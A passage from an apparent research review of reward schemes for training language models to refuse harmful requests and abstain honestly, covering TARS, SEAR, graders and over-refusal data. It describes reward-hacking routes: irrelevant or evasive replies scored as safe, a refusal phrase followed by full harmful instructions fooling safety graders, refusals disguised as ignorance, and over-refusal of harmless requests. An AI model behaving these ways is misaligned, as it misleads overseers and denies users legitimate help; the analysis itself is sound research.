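$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(H) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

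Here *m* is the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer in any category. *H* is a score from a general reward model, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A response with incorrectly formatted reasoning gets 0. Refusing a harmful prompt carries no penalty, but refusing a harmless one loses most of the points for helpfulness.

Kim and colleagues first tried the safety reward on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. The reward did not favor thinking about the prompt, because an irrelevant reply can be as safe as a well-reasoned refusal. An example is telling a user who asks how to make a Molotov cocktail that cocktails are sweet.

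They therefore added ordinary requests and harmless but suspicious-looking ones, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mixtures that were between 10% and 90% harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but also made them refuse more. To see why, suppose that a model can't tell certain harmful and harmless prompts apart. On the harmful ones, a refusal scores 1 and an answer 0.2, and on the harmless ones, a refusal scores 0.1 and an answer 0.8. Refusing them all earns a higher average reward than answering them all once harmful prompts make up more than 47% of the group. Including more harmless prompts therefore discourages refusal, even though the reward formula contains no penalty for it.

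The researchers measured safety under four kinds of attack and measured compliance on the harmless prompts in XSTest. TARS gave a better trade-off between the two than supervised training, training on preferred and rejected responses, or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. The TARS model also outperformed Llama 3.1 8B, which is several times its size. For the even mixture, when the model finished its reasoning properly, TARS resisted 92.8% of GCG attacks and 94.5% of PAIR attacks, compared with 82.7% and 73.0% for the supervised model. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, while PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting the request.

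The separate rewards contributed less than the mixture of prompts. When Kim and colleagues scored harmful prompts with the general reward model instead of the moderation tool, the trade-off between safety and refusals was about equally good. Mixing prompts with separate rewards did give developers a wider range of models to choose from, including safer ones that refused more often. Adding the suspicious-looking harmless prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe.

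### Rewarding harmful reasoning and a safe answer

Kim and Kumar developed SEAR, a successor to TARS, in June 2026. They had found that several open-weight models rarely explored the harmful side of a request in their reasoning, and that when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. They wanted a model that could think through a harmful interpretation, recognize it as harmful and still answer safely, because this should also help it recognize when a suspicious-looking request is harmless.

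On harmful prompts, SEAR gives opposite rewards to the two parts of a response. If *m* is again the moderation tool's highest harm score, the reasoning *z* and the answer *y* earn

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\bigl(m(z),\ 0.3\bigr), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m(y)$$

The limit of 0.3 keeps the model from gaining anything by making its reasoning more and more harmful. On harmless prompts, the whole response earns a helpfulness score, half of which comes from a language model that checks for refusals. In one example, a prompt contains a guide to blackmail, and the trained model works through the steps in its reasoning, notes that blackmail is illegal, and refuses.

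Adding the two rewards doesn't work well, because a high score for one part can outweigh a low score for the other. Suppose one response has harmful reasoning (0.3) and a slightly unsafe answer (0.9), while another has harmless reasoning (0) and a safe answer (1). The totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so training reinforces every token of the first response, including its worse answer. SEAR computes a separate advantage for each part, so it reinforces the reasoning of the first response and the answer of the second.

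In the experiment with added rewards, the model's reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. When Kim and Kumar then left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, harmful reasoning declined instead, because it usually came with harmful answers and training was now mostly improving the answers. Only separate advantages produced harmful reasoning together with safe answers.

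The combined score in the next table covers safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts. The last two columns show the safety of answers when another model had written the start of the reasoning and made it harmful:

| Training | Combined score | Harmful start, ClearHarm | Harmful start, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
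| SEAR (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| TARS (7 billion parameters) | 0.909 | – | – |

SEAR has the best results in every column, but the margins are small. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs to get each of the first three models, because results varied between and within runs. The combined score is also generous, because it is the quadratic mean of safety and compliance (the square root of the average of their squares). A perfectly safe model that refuses every harmless request would still get 0.71. A score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both measures, or 99% on safety and 87% on compliance.

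SEAR and the Qwen team's rewards also reflect opposite views of reasoning. Both of the Qwen team's rewards count unsafe reasoning against the model even if the final answer is safe, while Kim and Kumar care mainly about the answer. Kim and Kumar's view is easier to defend when users can't see the reasoning, because a blackmailer who can see it could use a detailed plan there even if the model then refuses.

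Training two models together, one to respond and one to give feedback on the responses, avoids training a single model toward opposite goals. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) used this method and reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal, with little loss of general helpfulness. The second model gave feedback for only 6.7% of ordinary requests, so most users wouldn't have to wait for a revision.

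### How the rewards can go wrong

All of these rewards depend on a grader's safety judgment, which a refusal phrase can distort. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that adding such a phrase to a harmful response can make safety graders, including Qwen3Guard, label it harmless. Under a safety-only reward, "I can't help with that" followed by full instructions could then receive the maximum score. The product could be even more vulnerable, because the helpfulness grader might still rate the instructions as helpful. With *h* at 0.9 and *s* wrongly at 1, the response would score 0.9, more than any of the four invented examples. The hybrid reward limits the gain if Qwen3Guard also labels the response a refusal, but the score would still rise from −10 to −5.

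The opposite mistake, failing to detect a refusal, can favor vague answers. The hybrid reward penalizes only what Qwen3Guard recognizes as a refusal, so an evasive reply with a helpfulness score of −2 scores three points higher than an honest refusal. Gao and colleagues saw the same kind of evasion with abstention. TARS gives full marks to an evasive or even blank reply to a harmful prompt. Safe-completion training is less prone to this problem because it scores a response's usefulness whether or not it counts as a refusal.

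A high price on refusing can also make it worthwhile to answer requests that the model should decline. Under the hybrid reward, suppose that a refusal scores −5, an unsafe answer −10 and a safe answer *H*. If an attempt to answer has a probability *p* of being safe, it has a higher expected score than refusing when

$$p > \frac{5}{10 + H}$$

The threshold is 50% for a safe answer worth 0 points and 33% for one worth 5. In the second case, attempting an answer would have a higher expected reward than refusing even if the answer were unsafe almost two times in three. Moving the refusal cap closer to −10 would encourage even riskier attempts, and moving it closer to 0 would weaken the incentive to offer safe help.

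SAFE-PRO and TARS penalize refusals only on harmless prompts. This removes this pressure on harmful prompts but makes accurate prompt labels critical. If a harmful prompt is labeled "harmless", TARS scores the response only for helpfulness, so a complete, dangerous answer can receive a higher reward than a refusal.

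## Scoring harm refusals and honest uncertainty in one training run

A general-purpose chatbot needs both harm refusals and abstentions, so its developers have to reward both in the same model. Most reward schemes score only some of the responses such a model can give. In this table, a dash marks a response that a scheme does not score. *H* is a reward model's helpfulness score, which has no fixed limits, while *h* (helpfulness) and *s* (safety) lie between 0 and 1.

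| Response | Binary | Ternary | Ternary, penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | Rule-based | Safety only | Hybrid | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *H* | *h* |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 if the grader misses the error | 1 | *H* | *h* |
| Warranted "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 to 1 if the question has no answer, otherwise −1 | – | 1 | *H*, or at most −5 | *h* |
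| Unwarranted "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | −1 | – | 1 | *H*, or at most −5 | *h* |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0 | – | – | −⅓ | 1 | at most −5 | *h* |
| Refusal of a harmful request | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | at most −5 | *h* |
| Compliance with a harmful request | – | – | – | −1 | 0 | at most −10 | *h* × *s* |

The third scheme comes from Abstain-R1, and the rule-based scores are the fixed points from OpenAI's experiment. The hybrid reward from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives "I don't know" one of two scores, depending on whether the grader counts it as a refusal.

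An error's penalty is the number of points it loses compared with the response the model should have given. Guessing at a question the model can't answer therefore has no penalty under the binary reward. Under Abstain-R1's scores, guessing earns one point more than honest abstention if the question has an answer. Harmful compliance is the only error that the safety-only reward penalizes.

The last two schemes and the rule-based one penalize over-refusal and harmful compliance. But they penalize a false answer only to the extent that the grader detects it, so the least penalized error is a confabulation that sounds helpful. The ternary reward deducts a full point for confabulation, provided that the grader has a reference answer, but it has no scores for harmful requests. No scheme in the table therefore reliably penalizes all four errors: confabulation, over-abstention, over-refusal and harmful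 compliance.

### Refusals that look like abstentions

Combining a reward scheme for harm refusals with one for abstentions requires a grader that can tell the two apart. Many graders don't distinguish "I can't help with that" from "I can't determine that", which begin the same way. When Son and colleagues measured the effect of changing a model's activations, they counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "unfortunately", so an honest "I cannot determine that" would also have counted.

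A language model grader can judge more than the wording of a response, but its instructions may still group harm refusals with honest uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering, including "I can't answer". The benchmark covers unanswerable questions, not safety refusals. Itai and colleagues also applied its grading instructions to 128 harmful requests, and the grader labeled all of Qwen3-4B's responses abstentions. Qwen3Guard instead reports whether a response is a refusal, without labeling the reason.

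Such a grader could cause a refusal penalty to fall on honest answers. Suppose that a developer applies the hybrid reward to factual questions, and that the helpfulness model gives an honest abstention 2 points and an invented answer 1. If the grader misclassifies the abstention as a refusal, the abstention's score drops to −5. If this happens to more than one in seven abstentions, inventing an answer scores higher on average. In a group of four abstentions and four inventions, one such error is enough, and GRPO then gives the abstentions an average advantage of −0.17 and the inventions +0.17.

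The opposite problem arises when abstaining has a neutral score. Suppose all eight responses to a harmless request decline it, four with "I can't help with that" (−⅓) and four with "I can't determine that" (0). The first four get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Training would teach the model to present its refusals as ignorance, and the measured over-refusal rate would fall even though users got no more help.

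Both predictions are inferences from the scoring rules, and none of the studies above trained a model to test them. The closest finding is that Gao and colleagues' model learned to give vague replies.

### Evidence that training one kind changes the other

Even a perfect grader wouldn't keep the two kinds of declining separate, because they share parameters. The most direct evidence comes from the supervised fine-tuning experiments of Son and colleagues. They trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on one dataset that teaches abstention and another that teaches harm refusal while discouraging over-refusal. They tried each dataset alone, both in either order, and both shuffled together. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, of TriviaQA questions declined and of TriviaQA questions answered correctly:

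| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 / 17 / 63 | 35 / 25 / 45 | 83 / 12 / 68 |
| Abstention only | 60 / 40 / 52 | 55 / 45 / 44 | 69 / 37 / 53 |
| Safety only | 12 / 32 / 49 | 20 / 40 / 39 | 80 / 42 / 45 |
| Abstention, then safety | 15 / 30 / 57 | 18 / 44 / 45 | 32 / 24 / 67 |
| Safety, then abstention | 75 / 50 / 42 | 66 / 44 / 41 | 84 / 45 / 44 |
| Both shuffled together | 16 / 48 / 38 | 22 / 41 / 40 | 36 / 41 / 43 |

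Abstention training more than doubled over-refusal in Llama and raised it by 20 points in Qwen, but lowered it by 14 points in Gemma. It also made all three models refuse more of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, by 10 to 13 points. Safety training made all three models decline more factual questions.

The shuffled run comes closest to training one model on harm refusal and abstention at once. It reduced over-refusal in every model, but on balance, more than 80% of the additional declines on TriviaQA replaced correct answers in Llama and Gemma, compared with about 30% in Qwen. Some of these correct answers may have been lost because the models lost knowledge, since their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also fell. Abstention training followed by safety training kept far more correct answers in Llama and Gemma. The reverse order brought over-refusal to between 66% and 84%.

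The changes in this table are more trustworthy than the levels. Son and colleagues report that the untrained Llama model refused 21% of the AdvBench prompts. But *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful answers from the same model on 0.8% of its AdvBench prompts. This gap is large enough to cast doubt on the levels, although differences in the prompts or the graders might explain part of it.

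Including answerable questions in the training data can limit the spillover. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added up to 2,000 abstentions to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3 8B, all on questions that were about recent events or had an unclear date. The model then declined about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. It also declined about 50% of other requests that it should decline, for reasons that included safety, up from about 40%. Neither rate rose when the researchers added one similar but answerable question for each abstention. The second rate doesn't show how much of the increase was in harm refusals, because it combines several reasons for declining.

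Making a model more truthful can also weaken its harm refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that led toward false answers, and they then pushed the model the other way:

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
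|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The researchers traced the effect to attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals, and disabling 20 of these shared heads also increased harmful compliance. This result is consistent with the increase in harm refusals after abstention training, because Mahmoud and colleagues pushed the model toward giving true answers, whereas Son and colleagues taught it to decline. In both experiments, harm refusals may simply have depended on the model's general willingness to answer.

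An intervention by Itai and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model abstained at first, but named a fictional actress when they suppressed the direction associated with harm refusals. The researchers warn that attempts to reduce excess abstention might weaken safety in the same way. They also found much less overlap between the directions for missing knowledge and harm than Son and colleagues had, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 compared with 0.70 to 0.79. The size of the overlap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Son and colleagues used prompts on matched topics and reported the layer with the greatest similarity, which would produce higher values.

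There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. They included versions of Tülu 3, an open model family, saved after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct responses, reduced abstention. Two models fine-tuned to reason at length also abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from.

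These reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

The AbstentionBench results also don't cover harm refusals. None of the reinforcement-learning studies above trained a model with a ternary reward and then measured its harm refusals, or penalized refusals and then measured its abstentions. The supervised results suggest that training one behavior is likely to affect the other, but they don't establish how much or even in which direction.

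### Choosing the reward by prompt type

One way to keep the two apart is to label each training prompt and use a different reward for each type. A simple version, invented here to fill in the missing scores, might look like this:

| Prompt | Good answer | Bad answer | "I don't know" | Harm refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 1 | −1 (false) | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful request | – | −1 (harmful) | 0 | 1 |

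Under GRPO, the two rows can use different scales because multiplying every score in one row by ten doesn't change its advantages. The balance between caution and helpfulness then depends mainly on the mix of prompts, as it does with TARS.

The model doesn't see which requests are labeled harmful, so a neutral score for "I don't know" can still lead it to give that response in place of a refusal. Suppose a request has a 40% chance of being harmful and, if it is harmless, the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly. Answering scores 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.04 on average, refusing scores −0.2 and "I don't know" scores 0. "I don't know" is therefore the best choice, even though the model's main doubt is about harm. Scoring it as −1 on harmful requests would prevent this, but answering would then have the highest average score, despite the 40% risk of doing harm.

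Labeling also takes effort and produces mistakes, as OpenAI found with its rule-based rewards. Some requests don't fit a single label. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image. The model can't produce the image, and its content policy may also forbid it.

For other requests, such as help breaking an unjust rule, the label is open to dispute. Pattison and colleagues found that models recognized the reasons against such rules in 57.5% of cases but usually declined to help.

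### Identifying the reason for declining

The grader can classify why the model declined each time, instead of relying on the prompt's label. Von Recum and colleagues developed 16 categories of reasons, divided into things a model *should not* do, such as revealing private information, and things it *cannot* do, such as answering without necessary context. They collected 8,650 refusals from public training data and chat logs, and had four people independently classify 501 of them.

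All four annotators chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% their choices covered four or more categories. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher. A reward also only has to distinguish "cannot" from "should not", which may be easier. But many of the refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer it from the request. A grader scoring such refusals would have to do the same, which amounts to labeling prompts.

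If the grader confuses harm refusals with honest abstentions, it changes how confident the model must be for guessing to score better than abstaining. Suppose that on factual questions a correct answer scores 1, an honest abstention scores 0, and a harm refusal or a wrong answer scores −1. If the grader mistakes one abstention in five for a harm refusal, abstaining scores −0.2 on average. The confidence threshold for guessing then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the model would guess somewhat more often.

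Requiring the model to state its reason makes the grader's job easier. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a special marker, either one for answering or one of five for different reasons to decline. An operator can make the model more or less likely to decline for a particular reason by changing how probable its marker has to be before the model uses it. Lowering this cutoff to 0.1 for two categories had these effects:

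| Type of request | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Has no settled answer | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Should be answered | 11.6% | 11.9% |

With one marker for all refusals, the same cutoff raised unnecessary declines from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate markers therefore allowed a targeted change that a single marker didn't. They worked less well for requests that treat the model as a person, because the model often gave a different reason for declining them and still declined many when the researchers suppressed that category's marker.

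The model also doesn't always behave as the marker indicates. In the version with a single refusal marker, it declined to answer after 46 of the 323 markers for answering (14%) and answered after 29 of the 1,048 refusal markers. In many of those 29 replies, the model first said it had no personal opinion and then gave useful information.

Jain and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their training never rewarded the markers. If reinforcement learning rewarded some reasons more than others, the model could learn to state whichever reason scored best. The training program can check a claim of ignorance against the other responses in the group, as KARL does. That check doesn't work for a claim that a request is harmful, so the grader still has to judge the request.

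Explanations may also reduce over-refusal directly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety-training responses into the refusal statement and its rationale. Models trained only on the rationales refused fewer harmless requests, usually with no loss of safety. A model trained this way has to connect its response to what is wrong with the request instead of to a stock phrase. This result doesn't cover abstentions, and the explanations make responses longer.

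### Testing both error rates

Separate test sets can reveal spillover with any reward design. Harmless requests that look suspicious test for over-refusal, and questions the model answered correctly before training test for over-abstention. A model that never declines would score perfectly on both sets, so a developer also needs harmful requests and questions the model got wrong before training. A single refusal rate across all four sets would not show which errors had changed.

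This makes evaluation more work, and one dataset for each error may not be enough. In AbstentionBench, models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Separate datasets also miss requests that raise both problems, such as a request for an invented person's phone number. Son and colleagues' matched prompts include such requests, but the researchers kept only the 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved correctly. Those models would make no errors on these sets, though the prompts could reveal errors that further training introduces.

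Grading errors distort a model's measured error rate most when its true error rate is low. The grader in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, a model that wrongly abstained on 2% of questions would appear to do so on about 13.5%. Human checks can show where a grader makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues checked 150 responses by hand and disagreed with their grader on 13. In 12 of these, the grader counted a qualified answer as an answer, although the rubric counted it as a refusal.
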